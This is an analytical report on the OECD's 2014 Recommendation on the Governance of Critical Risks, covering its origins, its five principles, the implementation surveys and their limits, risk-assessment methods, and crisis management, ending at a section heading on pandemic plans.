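# The OECD's 2014 Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks

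## Where the Recommendation came from, what force it has and how compliance is measured

The *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* is a non-binding international text on how national governments should prepare for and respond to disasters that could disrupt a whole country, such as earthquakes, pandemics and terrorist attacks. The Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted it in Paris on 6 May 2014. Most of its ten pages list things that governments "should" do, under five principles. Forty-one governments have accepted the Recommendation, and the OECD has run two rounds of surveys, in 2016 and from 2022, to find out how far they follow it.

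### Legal force

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, whose governments use it to compare policies, gather statistics and agree common standards on subjects from taxation to chemical safety. Its governing body is the Council, where each member country has a seat. Specialist committees of national officials prepare texts for the Council to consider.

The OECD Council can adopt Decisions and Recommendations. According to a note to the official French version, the OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur la gouvernance des risques majeurs* (2014), a Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, while a Recommendation has no legal force. A Recommendation is a political commitment, with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it (OECD, 2026). Adherents are the governments that have accepted a given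 Recommendation. About 180 Recommendations are in force, on many subjects.

In an annual update on its standards, the OECD (2025) attributes what it calls a high level of implementation to the evidence behind the standards, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow. The update comes from the OECD's legal directorate, which is describing its own work. The consensus argument also seems weak for a text on disasters. Adoption by consensus shows that no government objected to the wording, but it is much weaker evidence that a finance ministry will later pay for flood defences or spare hospital beds.

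All OECD members are Adherents, as are Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia, three non-members that accepted the Council's invitation. Because every member adheres, adherence is weak evidence of a particular government's enthusiasm for the Recommendation.

### From emerging risks to a Council text

Before 2014 the OECD had mostly dealt with such dangers one at a time. The preamble cites earlier Recommendations on chemical accidents (1988), earthquake safety in schools (2005), the protection of critical information systems (2008) and the financing of catastrophes (2010). The OECD also worked on risk more broadly. In the early 2000s it drew up an Agenda for Action on emerging risks, and in 2011 it followed this with *Future Global Shocks*, a report on disruptive events that are unlikely or unforeseeable but do great damage.

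The High Level Risk Forum, also created in 2011, is a standing OECD body in which government officials, company risk managers, think tanks and civil society groups compare how they deal with risk. It answers to the Public Governance Committee. In May 2013 ministers at a Council meeting discussed how governments could better anticipate and manage complex problems, including risks. The Forum then developed the Recommendation, and the OECD took public comments on a draft until 28 February 2014. The committee proposed the final version to the Council, which adopted it less than ten weeks after the consultation closed. One change from the draft was to make partnerships with the private sector a separate item, under which governments should look for shared interests with companies, build trusted networks for information about weak points in infrastructure and supply chains, and draw on private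 expertise and finance.

The preamble names no particular disaster, but the OECD's second report on implementation, *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2026), gives a list that includes the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe, the H1N1 and H5N1 influenza outbreaks, MERS and Ebola, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and several large terrorist attacks. In the OECD's view, damage to one system spread to others in each case. It blames tightly connected technology, global travel, dense cities and other features of modern economies that exist for the sake of efficiency but let risk build up without anyone having planned it.

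*Boosting Resilience through Innovative Risk Governance*, the OECD background study that fed into the Recommendation, describes how drought in the United States disrupted freight in 2012 and 2013. It reports that the Mississippi, which carries about USD 180 billion of goods a year, fell so low that barges had to cut their usual loads by two-thirds.

In a note accompanying the Recommendation, the OECD estimated that natural and human-made disasters had cost its members and the BRIC countries (Brazil, Russia, India and China) nearly USD 1.5 trillion over the previous decade, or roughly USD 150 billion a year. This estimate shows the scale of the problem, not how much the Recommendation could save, and it includes losses in the BRIC countries, which have never adhered to the Recommendation.

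Private firms also took part in the work. In *OECD Recommendation on the governance of critical risks*, a notice on its website, the consultancy Oliver Wyman describes itself as a member of the project's steering group and a strategic partner of the Forum, and reports that it worked closely with the OECD on developing the text. It also planned to help the OECD add detail and best practices afterwards. Oliver Wyman sells advice on risk, and its parent company, Marsh McLennan, is one of the world's largest insurance brokers. Parts of the Recommendation suit such a business. For example, it recommends that governments highly exposed to disasters include market mechanisms in their plans so that households and companies can pass financial risk to insurers and capital markets. That may be good advice, and the firm does not specify which clauses it worked on, but it had a commercial interest in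 governments and companies taking risk management more seriously.

### What counts as a critical risk

The Recommendation defines critical risks as "threats and hazards that pose the most strategically significant risk", judged by how likely they are and whether the disruption would matter to the nation as a whole. A hazard can be natural or man-made. The Recommendation does not define "threat", but elsewhere it uses the word mainly for harm that people cause, such as terrorism and organised crime.

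The definition covers three kinds of danger:

- sudden events, such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks
- gradual events, such as pandemics
- steady-state risks, meaning harms that are present all the time, notably from illicit trade and organised crime

The third kind, organised crime, differs from the others because it has no date of onset and no recovery phase. Including it means that governments should weigh smuggling networks on the same scale as floods, as the Council recommends under Principle 2.

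The Council set no threshold for how likely or how severe a danger must be to count as a critical risk. It recommended that governments consider how plausible an event is as well as how probable, so dangers can qualify even if they have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. The official English text defines critical risks as the *most* strategically significant ones, which implies a ranking, while the official French text requires only "un risque stratégique significatif" (a significant strategic risk), which is closer to a minimum standard. In practice, each government draws up its own list. The examples are also open-ended. The 2014 text does not mention artificial intelligence, but in the summary of its second report the OECD includes it among the technological risks that governments need to understand better.

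Several other terms recur in the text. Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to adversity. Core capabilities are the people and technical means needed for tasks on which national preparedness depends. A national risk assessment compares a country's main risks so that the government can set priorities. Sense making means working out, as a crisis unfolds, what is happening, how it may develop, which values are at stake and what remains uncertain. Transboundary effects spread across national borders or between economic sectors or administrations. Measures to reduce risk can be structural, like dams, dykes and anti-bomb walls, or non-structural, like building codes, land-use rules and early warnings.

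The recommendations fall under five principles. They are sections II to VI of the legal text, because section I contains the definitions, but they are Principles 1 to 5 in this report.

1. Take a comprehensive approach to national risk that covers all hazards in one system and looks across borders.
2. Prepare through foresight, risk assessment and financial planning.
3. Raise awareness, so that households, businesses and international partners invest in prevention.
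4. Build the capacity to adapt in a crisis by coordinating resources across government and beyond it.
5. Be transparent and accountable about decisions on risk, and keep learning from experience and science.

All five are based on what the OECD calls a whole-of-society approach, in which individuals, businesses, voluntary bodies and every level of government take part. The reason is that a national government often has neither the legal authority nor the means to manage a risk that crosses borders and sectors, and private companies run much of the infrastructure that would fail.

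### Monitoring and the two surveys

The Recommendation's last clause instructs the Public Governance Committee to monitor implementation and to report to the Council within three years of adoption and "regularly thereafter". The clause contains no penalty for governments that do nothing or do not answer the committee's questions.

The committee's first report to the Council was due in May 2017, three years after the Recommendation was adopted, and was probably late. The OECD calls it "the 2017 Report", and one chapter of the second report gives 2017 as its year of publication, but the second report's foreword says it was submitted to the Council in 2018. A library record also gives 2018 for the published version, the OECD's *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* (2018). According to a programme on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, the Forum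 was due to review countries' progress at a December meeting, apparently in 2017. So 2018 is the better date for both submission and publication. The next report did not follow until 2026, a long gap for reports that were meant to be made "regularly".

Both reports draw mainly on questionnaires that the OECD sent to governments through the Forum. The first used a 2016 survey. The second used two surveys, one on the governance of critical risks in general and one on critical infrastructure such as power, transport and telecommunications. The OECD dates this work to between 2022 and 2025.

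Published figures conflict on how many governments answered the surveys. For 2016, Marsh McLennan's page on *Assessing Global Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* gives 34 countries, while the OECD's second report gives the 2016 results out of 36. The OECD had 35 members at the end of 2016, so a total of 36 would have to include at least one non-member. For the second round, the abstract of the second report mentions a survey of 34 countries, but the results for individual questions are mostly out of 27. Perhaps 34 governments answered at least one of the two questionnaires and 27 answered the general one, though this is a guess. The relevant total for any finding is the one reported for that question, which in the second round is usually 27, or about two-thirds of the 41 Adherents.

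The missing responses matter for some of the OECD's broader statements. In the summary of the second report, it writes that "all Adherents" have set up ways to consult stakeholders on disaster policy. Answers from 27 governments, or even 34, cannot establish this for all 41, unless the OECD's own desk research filled the gap. The governments that did not reply may also differ from those that did, since a government with a new national strategy to show has more reason to complete a long questionnaire than one without.

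Comparing the two rounds is even harder, because fewer governments answered in 2022. In 2016, 17 of 36 governments shared information about terrorist threats with the operators of critical infrastructure. In 2022 only 9 of 27 did, and the OECD presents this fall from 47% to 33% as a decline. But if the same 27 governments had also answered in 2016, and eight of the nine others had been sharing information, then 9 of the 27 would have been sharing it in both years. This exact case is unlikely, but a partial overlap would be enough to remove much of the drop. With only 27 answers, a single government also moves the result by almost four percentage points. Small differences like these deserve caution, including in the eight areas where the OECD says implementation has "slightly regressed" since 2016.

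Governments report on their own compliance, often by choosing "yes", "partially" or "no", and "partially" can cover anything from a token effort to a nearly complete one. The wording of a question also makes a large difference. Only 8 of 27 governments said they publish the evidence behind their assessments of critical risks, but 17 said they give risk information to the private sector. The Forum developed the standard, and its delegates both helped design the surveys and answered them, for which they are thanked by Radisch and Alfonzo Santamaria, the OECD officials who mainly wrote the second report. Marsh McLennan, the parent of the consultancy that had advised on the text, was also involved throughout the first review. As a partial safeguard, OECD staff did their own desk research for the second report and validated the answers.

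None of this makes the surveys useless. They are reasonably good at showing which documents and bodies exist, because a national strategy or a published risk register is hard to invent. Admissions of failure also carry more weight than claims of success, since a government rating itself will usually lean towards the flattering answer. (Usually, but not always: a civil protection agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to report gaps.)

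The surveys are much worse at showing whether governments' preparations work. Before COVID-19, all but one of the governments that answered the second survey had assessed a human pandemic as a critical risk, but the OECD concluded that several of the capabilities they had built were too small for the pandemic.

The OECD's second report also includes figures on actual disasters. Average deaths from disasters have fallen across Adherents in recent decades, especially when outlier events are excluded, while economic losses keep rising in about a third of them. The OECD takes the fall in deaths as evidence that investment in protection has succeeded. That may be right, but the fall is weak evidence that the Recommendation has worked. The comparison of death rates covers 2000 to 2020, so most of it predates any effect the Recommendation could have had. It also leaves out COVID-19 and heatwaves,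 and it ends before the earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 48,000 people in Türkiye. Such averages also depend heavily on luck. A few extreme events drove up the figures for economic damage in Chile and New Zealand, whatever their governments had done.

The surveys also cannot show whether governments acted because of the Recommendation. Nearly all respondents told the OECD that it had inspired their national strategies in some respect. A few governments cite OECD work in published documents. Germany cites the Recommendation in its 2022 strategy on resilience to disasters, and Ireland cites OECD guidance several times in its guideline on critical infrastructure. These citations show that officials had read the text, but not that they would have written anything different without it. Every OECD member is an Adherent, so there is no obvious group of similar countries outside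 the Recommendation to compare them with.

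## National strategy, risk assessment and foresight

Under Principles 1 and 2, a government should write a national strategy that names the capabilities it needs and who is responsible for what, and someone in central government should align ministries, local government and companies with it. Officials should scan for new dangers and rank them alongside the known ones in a national risk assessment. The government should then use the ranking to guide spending, and should set rules for paying for losses before a disaster strikes. The OECD's surveys suggest that more governments now have strategies and risk assessments, but that the ranking often has little effect on what they buy.

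### Strategy, leadership and core capabilities

Under Principle 1, a national strategy should cover what the OECD Council calls the "full country portfolio of critical risks", with goals for every phase from prevention to recovery. It should also identify core capabilities, which the Council does not name but which would seem to include search-and-rescue teams, spare hospital beds and backup power. Planning for all hazards in one system makes these capabilities easier to justify, because the same field hospital can be used after an earthquake, a chemical accident or a bombing. Such planning also helps officials notice where one failure would cause another, as when a flood cuts the electricity to a town's water pumps.

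In Japan Spotlight's *Disaster Risk Mitigation*, an OECD official said that the organisation does not distinguish between natural and man-made disasters, and that governments need to assess economic, political and natural risks together. Someone therefore needs enough authority to settle disputes when, for example, a health ministry, an interior ministry and a regional government compete for the same money. The OECD Council recommends national leadership, and platforms where ministries, local authorities and outside bodies meet, but lets each government decide which office leads.

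Many governments now have a strategy, and the OECD found that most have updated theirs since 2016. The strategies usually cover all hazards, though they often omit recovery and reconstruction. Most Adherents have also not set out and developed the core capabilities they would need in a major disaster, which is a bigger gap. Without these, a strategy is mostly a statement of intent, because it does not show how many beds, pumps or trained people the country lacks.

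Principle 2 also covers maintaining capabilities. Governments should fund them at every level, train specialists and buy equipment that different services can use together. They should also inspect local civil protection services and be able to sanction those that fall below minimum standards. The sanctions would apply to the local services, not to the ministries that may control their budgets.

### How a national risk assessment works

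A risk assessment usually starts with what a country wants to protect, such as lives, public services and the environment. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025), from the Tony Blair Institute, calls these "objects of value". Officials and outside experts then list the dangers, often with a scenario for each. Experts can estimate the deaths and costs if a river flooded 50,000 homes in the capital, but "flood" alone is too vague to score. They judge how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do, then compare the results.

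The OECD Council also recommends that governments use the best available evidence and fund new research where evidence is lacking. They should keep inventories of where people and assets are exposed, and work out how one event could set off others. After a disaster, they should measure the damage as soon as possible and use the results to revise their risk assessments. They should also map organised crime and other illicit activity.

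Ireland has two national risk assessments, which the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* describes in a study of four countries. The prime minister's department publishes one on strategic risks every year after consulting the public. The Department of Defence produces one on emergencies every three years. It trains groups of experts to score risks consistently and plots the results on a grid of impact and probability.

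The Council recommends that governments judge plausibility as well as likelihood, but does not define plausibility. In ordinary use, likelihood is about how often something happens, and plausibility is about whether there is a credible way for it to happen. The difference matters most for threats from people. Unlike floods, terrorists may respond to new defences by picking another target, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. New technologies have no past record to use.

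Plausibility is a low standard. An event can be plausible at odds of 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000, so a government deciding which of two plausible disasters to prioritize still needs at least a rough probability range for each.

### A worked example

In an invented example, risk A has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a loss of 1 billion, and risk B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a loss of 1 trillion. The expected yearly loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, which gives 100 million for A and ten times as much, 1 billion, for B.

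Experience would suggest the opposite. Over 30 years, A has a 96% chance of happening at least once and B has a 3% chance, so an official will probably end a career remembering several cases of A and none of B.

A grid can lead to the same mistake. Suppose it has five bands for likelihood and five for impact, each ten times the one below. The top likelihood band is 1 in 10 or more, and the top impact band is any loss of 10 billion or more. Assessors multiply the two scores to rank the risks.

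| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Expected yearly loss | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 3 |
| Impact score | 4 | 5 |
| Product of scores | 20 | 15 |

A now ranks above B, partly because the top impact band has no ceiling, so a loss of 1 trillion gets the same score as a loss of 10 billion. Multiplying the scores also distorts the result, because each step on the scale stands for a factor of ten. If the impact scale continued upwards, B would score 7 for impact, and its product would be 21, barely above A's 20. Adding the scores on this extended scale would give A 9 and B 10, and the one-point gap would correctly stand for a tenfold difference.

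Expected loss has problems too. It depends heavily on B's probability, which nobody can measure with any confidence. At 1 in 10,000 the two risks are equal, and at 1 in 100 B is a hundred times worse than A. Expected loss is also an average, so it does not show whether the country could survive the loss.

Governments deciding which risks to spend money on need to consider how much the spending would reduce each risk, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose risk A causes average losses of 100 million a year and risk B causes 1 billion. If spending 50 million a year halved the probability of A, it would save 50 million a year on average and just pay for itself. If the same money cut the probability of B by only a tenth, it would save 100 million. But if no affordable measure makes B less likely or less harmful, the money should go to A, however large B is in the assessment.

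### Paying for losses

A contingent liability is a cost that a government must pay only if a particular event occurs. Under Principle 2, governments should estimate these costs, disclose them in the national budget and, as far as possible, write the rules for compensation before an emergency. They should also consider how losses would fall on households, businesses and insurers. Without rules set in advance, a government will find it hard after a flood to refuse compensation to anyone, including people who chose not to insure. If it pays them all, fewer people will insure next time.

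The two invented risks also need different kinds of finance. A reserve fund that receives 100 million a year would, on average, cover the losses from A. A fund for B that received 1 billion a year, its expected annual loss, would take 1,000 years to save enough for one event. For losses of that size, governments have to rely on borrowing, insurance abroad or agreed limits on what they will pay.

In November 2023, the OECD Council adopted a separate Recommendation on the financial effects of disasters on individuals, businesses, local government and public finances, according to PreventionWeb's *OECD recommendation on building financial resilience to disaster risks*.

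### Pandemics as a test

The OECD reports that significantly more Adherents have a national risk assessment than in 2016, and that governments have updated most of these assessments at least once.

Before the pandemic, 21 of the 27 governments that answered the OECD questionnaire had assessed the risk of pandemic influenza. Only 7 had assessed a coronavirus pandemic, and 9 had assessed some other type. Most governments had therefore anticipated a pandemic but not one caused by a coronavirus, even though a coronavirus had already caused the SARS outbreak.

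Boyd and Wilson (2021) point out in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* that New Zealand's pandemic plan focused narrowly on influenza, and that the country's leaders had not considered closing the border or running quarantine facilities, which turned out to be the most effective measures. They recommend assessing the risk of pandemics in general instead of influenza pandemics alone.

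Still, planning for the wrong virus probably mattered less than the shortage of supplies. Masks, ventilators and spare factory capacity are useful against both influenza and coronaviruses, and governments that had assessed the danger had too little of what they needed. The OECD concludes that a key difficulty is turning assessments into decisions that require large public investments, such as stockpiles, a wider range of suppliers and reserve capacity to make essential goods. It saw the same difficulty when Russia's war against Ukraine led to shortages of gas and fuel. In both cases, governments would have had to pay every year for safeguards they hoped never to use.

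This judgement partly reflects hindsight. A government may list dozens of risks and cannot prepare fully for all of them, but the public judges it by the one that happened. That is a weaker excuse for pandemics, because nearly every government that answered had assessed them.

Spending also tends to follow the latest shock. The World Health Organization warned in *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* that money was moving from health to defence and national security. According to the Tony Blair Institute, counterterrorism dominated many security services for two decades after the attacks of September 2001, until Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed low weapons stocks and energy systems with little resilience.

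The institute argues that regular assessments should correct such swings by guiding investment. It cites an unnamed Eastern European country where its staff helped with the first government-wide assessment. The assessment identified risks that no department was managing, and ministries must now include risk evaluation in their yearly planning. The institute is describing its own client, and it reports no change in the country's budget. But finding unmanaged risks is useful, and it is what the Council wanted when it recommended that strategies clarify who is responsible.

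### Which strategies drew on the Recommendation

Germany and Ireland cite OECD work in published documents. The OECD also says the Recommendation contributed to France's National Resilience Strategy and the United Kingdom's National Resilience Framework. Countries including Colombia, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg and Morocco used it to assess their policies, review legislation or reorganise the responsible institutions. This information comes largely from what governments told the OECD.

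EU law, rather than the Recommendation, may well explain why European countries carry out national risk assessments. In December 2013, less than five months before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, the European Union passed Decision 1313/2013 on civil protection. According to the European Commission, it requires governments to report every three years on their risk assessments, capabilities and main prevention measures. Twenty-two of the 41 Adherents are EU members, so they would have had to do much of this work even without the Recommendation. Respondents also told the OECD, as an example of the Recommendation's use, that a national risk assessment is a condition for receiving EU regional funds. If so, the OECD may have influenced the condition, but the money probably did more than the Recommendation to persuade finance ministries.

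The growth is also hard to measure because assessments take different forms. An OECD overview in Jacobzone's *Country Risk Assessment and Management* (2018) lists state-level assessments in Australia and one under development in France. Twenty member countries had enough experience by 2018 for the OECD to compare them in *National Risk Assessments* (2018).

The Recommendation probably helped officials design their strategies and gave them something to cite in arguments with colleagues. It seems less likely to have caused most of the growth in risk assessments. A better test would be whether assessments spread as quickly among Adherents outside the EU, such as Canada, Chile and Japan.

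### Extreme risks

Some critics think national risk assessments leave out the most important dangers. Boyd and Wilson are concerned with global catastrophes, which could kill a tenth or more of humanity or cause trillions of dollars of damage, including those that could lead to human extinction. Their examples include engineered pandemics, nuclear winter, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. They criticize the assessments of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, not the OECD Recommendation.

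They found that New Zealand kept its risk register secret. The UK published one, but it mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, referred to artificial intelligence only once, in passing, and did not list risks in order of expected loss. They also argue that registers rely too much on historical data. If a few enormous events account for most of a country's expected harm, a register based on the recent past will "quite possibly omit almost all the risk".

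This last claim is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on probabilities for events that have never happened. The worked example shows why it could be true, but also that a tenfold error in estimating the probability of B was enough to remove B's lead over A.

A stronger point, in my invented figures as in real budgets, concerns national borders.

Risk registers usually count only domestic losses, as Boyd and Wilson note. Suppose B's loss of 1 trillion is spread across the world and one country bears 1% of it. That country's expected loss from B is 10 million a year, a tenth of its expected loss from A. Each government could then correctly rank B low for its own country, and nobody would prepare for it. The Council recommends international cooperation on linked risks, but Principle 2 is about national assessments that serve national priorities.

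The surveys support part of the criticism. The OECD found that the most common tools for anticipating risks focus on the best-known ones. Fewer governments than in 2016 reported supporting research on specific emerging risks, or research and modelling of the links between critical risks, even though the first report had called for more attention to both. Use of local risk assessments also fell. The declines are slight and the two groups of respondents differ, but the surveys show no sign of the improvement the OECD had wanted.

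### The framework for emerging risks

In 2024 the OECD published a method for dealing with such risks, the OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*. An emerging critical risk is a critical risk that is either new or familiar but changing under new conditions. The framework has seven steps:

1. Detect emerging risks early.
2. Assess them and share the information.
3. Check how well the government could manage them and where the gaps are.
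4. Develop recommendations and put them in order of priority.
5. Run exercises to test preparedness.
6. Write strategic plans that can adapt.
7. Build the recommendations into policy and budgets.

The framework came more from the OECD's own concerns than from outside criticism. The High Level Risk Forum welcomed it at a meeting on crisis anticipation. According to the OECD, the report on implementation had identified anticipating crises as a key challenge.

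The OECD has also developed a foresight method for the early steps. It starts with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change that can draw on patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. Analysts then trace the consequences of a possible event outwards in rings, estimate how one event would affect others, and write scenarios of different futures in which the risks could interact. The method is meant to widen the range of possibilities that officials consider rather than predict which will occur. In *Mapping emerging critical risks*, Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria (2024) also want governments to address risks before they become critical.

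OECD staff compared Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States with the framework, using documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials. They rated each country on a five-level scale from "nascent" to "pioneering". Israel reached the second-highest level or better on most steps. Its emergency authority combines the threat assessments of different agencies into one document, which the cabinet approves and which binds every ministry.

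Korea set up a centre for identifying new risks after the Itaewon disaster of 2022. The centre's reports feed into national plans, and officials write to the responsible agencies every six months to follow up. The agencies do not have to comply, but some regulations have changed as a result. Ireland identifies risks well but holds no regular exercises for emerging ones, and nobody at the centre of government has the power to audit whether departments act. In the United States, where the study covered only the Department of Homeland Security, no direct process links the assessment of emerging risks to budgets.

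The ratings measure procedures, and a country with good procedures can still fail to foresee a crisis. Israel has the best ratings of the four countries, yet the Hamas attack of October 2023 surprised its government. A sample of four is also too small to show which arrangements work best.

The most useful finding, reported in the closing chapter of the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, is that all four countries have ways to recognise emerging risks but often struggle to act on them. One American official blamed a "lack of incentives", since leaders are reluctant to take on a new responsibility without new money. COVID-19 exposed the same failure, and a better method of spotting risks will not fix it.

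The framework also addresses only part of Boyd and Wilson's criticism, because it is designed for risks that are new or changing. Some of the worst dangers, such as a supervolcanic eruption, are neither. The OECD has taken some interest in these, and its *Risk governance* page mentions a workshop held with its Strategic Foresight Unit to find overlaps with the unit's research on "Existential Risks".

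### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence has entered this work only recently. The OECD lists it among the subjects governments should understand better, and in the second report uses it as an example of a technology whose risks governments must handle while also considering economic competitiveness and national security.

The OECD study of emerging risks gives the most detailed treatment, describing how an expert group on the future of AI chose its priorities. The group reviewed about 250 sources and found 36 potential risks. In 2023 its members rated each risk for importance and for how much governments could do about it, then settled on ten after further discussion. These include more sophisticated cyberattacks, races in which developers invest too little in safety, and AI systems whose objectives do not match human values. The ratings are a reasonable way to set an agenda,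 but they do not estimate probabilities or losses, so a government could not use them to rank AI against floods or pandemics.

Since Boyd and Wilson wrote, the United Kingdom has done more than mention AI risks in passing. In 2023 it set up a central team to assess them and introduced an AI Risk Register, which, according to the OECD, covers risks to national security, the economy and society.

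## Prevention, public awareness and crisis management

Principle 3 covers what governments should do before a disaster: inform the public, invest in protection and keep essential services running. Principle 4 covers how they should manage the crises that still occur.

### Informing the public

The OECD Council recommends "two-way communication" about risk. Governments should give people accurate information in forms that suit different communities, and people should be able to respond. Their responses are useful because residents often know which road floods first, and because an agency that never learns why people ignored an evacuation order will probably repeat the same wording mistakes in the next one. Governments should also tell households in advance what to do in an emergency, and teach it in schools so that pupils take the advice home.

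Governments have made more progress in informing the public about risks than in hearing back from it. The OECD reports that almost all Adherents have tools to raise awareness of extreme weather, and that more can now use real-time monitoring to alert communities. The OECD's *Raising awareness of critical risks and fostering investments in risk prevention* cites national guides such as Sweden's *If Crisis or War Comes* and Poland's *Be ready*. But fewer respondents than in 2016 reported using two-way communication before and during crises, and slightly fewer reported using schools to promote awareness.

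Listening to the public also brings in bad information. In *Enhancing two-way communication in disaster management in the EU*, Vollmer, Overmeyer and Kaluza point out that social media can give relief organisations reports from the affected area but also spread misinformation quickly. Some governments now teach the public how disinformation campaigns work, because these campaigns have made people doubt official warnings.

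People who know about a risk often do little about it. In an EU survey summarised in PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk awareness and preparedness of the EU population*, 58% of respondents felt unprepared for a disaster. Almost half kept torches or candles, but only 29% stockpiled food and drink and 20% kept emergency water. The OECD's *Trends in Risk Communication Policies and Practices* describes rare, severe events as particularly hard to communicate. Households that have never had a long water outage have little reason, from experience, to store water.

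### Protection and its costs

The Council recommends combining structural and non-structural measures, which can offset each other's weaknesses. A flood barrier, for example, may encourage people to build behind it, putting more homes at risk if water comes over the top. Land-use rules can prevent this, and Principle 3 includes planning to reduce the number of people and assets in exposed areas.

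Early warning gives people time to evacuate, but they can't take their houses with them. This may partly explain why deaths from disasters have fallen more consistently than economic losses. The OECD cites evidence that countries with good warning systems for several hazards have lower disaster mortality.

Governments should also use taxes and regulation to promote reserve capacity, a wider range of suppliers and back-up systems. Without such measures, companies will probably invest too little in these. A water company pays the whole cost of a second generator, but most of the benefit in a power cut goes to its customers.

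The Council recommends using cost-benefit analysis to choose between such measures, comparing each measure's cost with the losses it would prevent. Few respondents told the OECD they use it to get the most from public investment in reducing exposure, which is a serious gap.

However, the method is biased towards protecting expensive homes. Suppose a barrier costs 500,000 a year and would protect 200 homes from a flood that comes once every 20 years on average. If a flood did 100,000 of damage to each home, the barrier would prevent average losses of 1 million a year and be worth building. If the homes were cheaper and the damage was 20,000 each, it would prevent average losses of only 200,000 a year and would not be judged worth building, even though just as many families would be flooded out. Governments can correct for this by counting injuries and displacement, or by giving more weight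 to the losses of poorer households.

### Critical infrastructure

Business continuity means that a company or public service can keep performing its core functions in a crisis, perhaps at a reduced level, and recover quickly. In *Strategic Crisis Management*, an OECD report that preceded the Recommendation, Baubion (2013) notes that privatisation and decentralisation have left many governments less able to act directly in sectors such as utilities. Under Principle 3, governments should therefore develop standards and toolkits that operators of power, transport and telecommunications can use to manage risks to their services. Small local businesses should take measures in proportion to their size.

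According to the foreword to the OECD's second report, the first implementation report identified gaps in reducing disaster risk, especially in critical infrastructure. Most governments now have some form of policy on critical infrastructure. The OECD's *Ensuring the resilience of critical infrastructure* found one in 22 of 23 countries, and in 18 it covered all hazards. The OECD also scored the 23 countries' governance of infrastructure resilience from 0 to 1. The average was 0.59, and scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.83. Countries did better at co-ordinating sectors than at using policy tools to favour the most cost-effective measures, which is consistent with the weak use of cost-benefit analysis elsewhere. The scores do not measure how often infrastructure services fail.

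Identifying which systems depend on each other is harder than writing a policy. According to BRINK's *What the World Can Learn from Finland’s Brush with Critical Infrastructure Failure*, only about a third of countries in an OECD survey mapped these links in any way. Governments also preferred voluntary frameworks to compulsory ones. Voluntary schemes may make operators more willing to discuss their weak points, but they don't settle who pays for backup equipment such as a second generator, and a company with thin margins can decline to buy it.

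Which sectors a government calls critical also matters. In an OECD survey published in 2018, only 7 of 34 countries counted health care as critical infrastructure, according to the OECD's *First lessons from government evaluations of COVID‑19 responses*. In 2020, most governments were trying harder to keep hospitals running than any other service.

SGI's *Viable Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a comparison of countries' policies, gives Finland a high score of 9 and describes its framework as closely aligned with the Recommendation. Finland organises its security strategy around society's vital functions, such as keeping the economy supplied, so planners can work out how to maintain a function whatever interrupts it.

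### Who carries the burden

Under the whole-of-society approach, the state provides information, rules and large defences, and co-ordinates the response. Firms keep their services running. Households prepare their homes, insure against losses where they can and, in the Council's words, take "greater responsibility for their own safety". Baubion adds that governments remain the last guarantor when everyone else can no longer cope.

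However, this can shift costs to people who cannot afford them. A tenant on a low wage cannot raise the foundations of a rented house, and may struggle to buy a week's food in advance. DKKV, a German association for disaster prevention, reports that almost 40% of respondents to what appears to be the same EU survey felt unable to prepare sufficiently, for lack of time or money. In *Aware, not yet prepared*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), 48% of respondents named limited time or resources as a major barrier, and 57% named a lack of awareness of local risks. Better information would therefore help some people but not all.

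British evidence seems to support this. Influence's *Emergency preparedness* (2026), a consultant's article in a public relations magazine, reviews new government research on public attitudes. Its headline describes preparation as "too expensive, worrying and wasteful". The article recommends making preparation simpler and easier to act on, which might reduce the worry but would do less about the expense.

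The Recommendation's wording only partly answers the objection. Under Principle 2, all actors should take responsibility "within the context of their resources", but this phrase appears in a clause on how losses fall on households, businesses and insurers. The clause under Principle 1 that invites households to take more responsibility has no such limit. Under Principle 3, governments should combine messages about self-protection with "incentives and tools". A grant for flood-proofing poor homes would qualify, but so would a tax deduction worth most to wealthy homeowners.

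The OECD has since acknowledged part of the problem, writing in the second report that COVID-19 showed how income inequality makes some groups more vulnerable and more exposed. Still, the objection supports helping poor households, not dropping household preparation altogether, because when families who can afford to prepare do so, emergency services have more time for those who cannot.

### Two ways of managing a crisis

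Principle 4 recommends two systems side by side. For known dangers, governments should have standard procedures, written plans and regular drills. For new ones, they should have flexible teams, expert advice and the capacity for sense making. Baubion sets out the same contrast in more detail, drawing on a workshop in Geneva in 2012:

| Task | Known danger | New or unexpected danger |
|---|---|---|
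| Planning | Plans for specific scenarios | General capabilities and networks |
| Training | Drills that test procedures | Strategic exercises that build networks |
| Early detection | Warning systems that trigger a plan | Foresight |
| Following events | Monitoring how the crisis develops | Sense making |
| Response | Standard operating procedures | Managing a large network of responders |

Crisis procedures based on past events allow a fast response. Korea, for instance, combines data on physical and social hazards in a system that can trigger a meeting of its central disaster headquarters. It did so after the Pohang earthquake of 2017, and officials did not have to debate whether the earthquake was an emergency. But such procedures can make people confident in the wrong response when an event is unlike earlier ones. Luxembourg's approach is better suited to unfamiliar events because its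 crisis cells have working groups that officials can expand or close as the situation changes.

Baubion stresses that the new methods add to the old ones and can build on them, and the Council took the same view. The flexible system still needs people who have met before, know the law and can reach the right contacts at night.

### How pandemic plans fared

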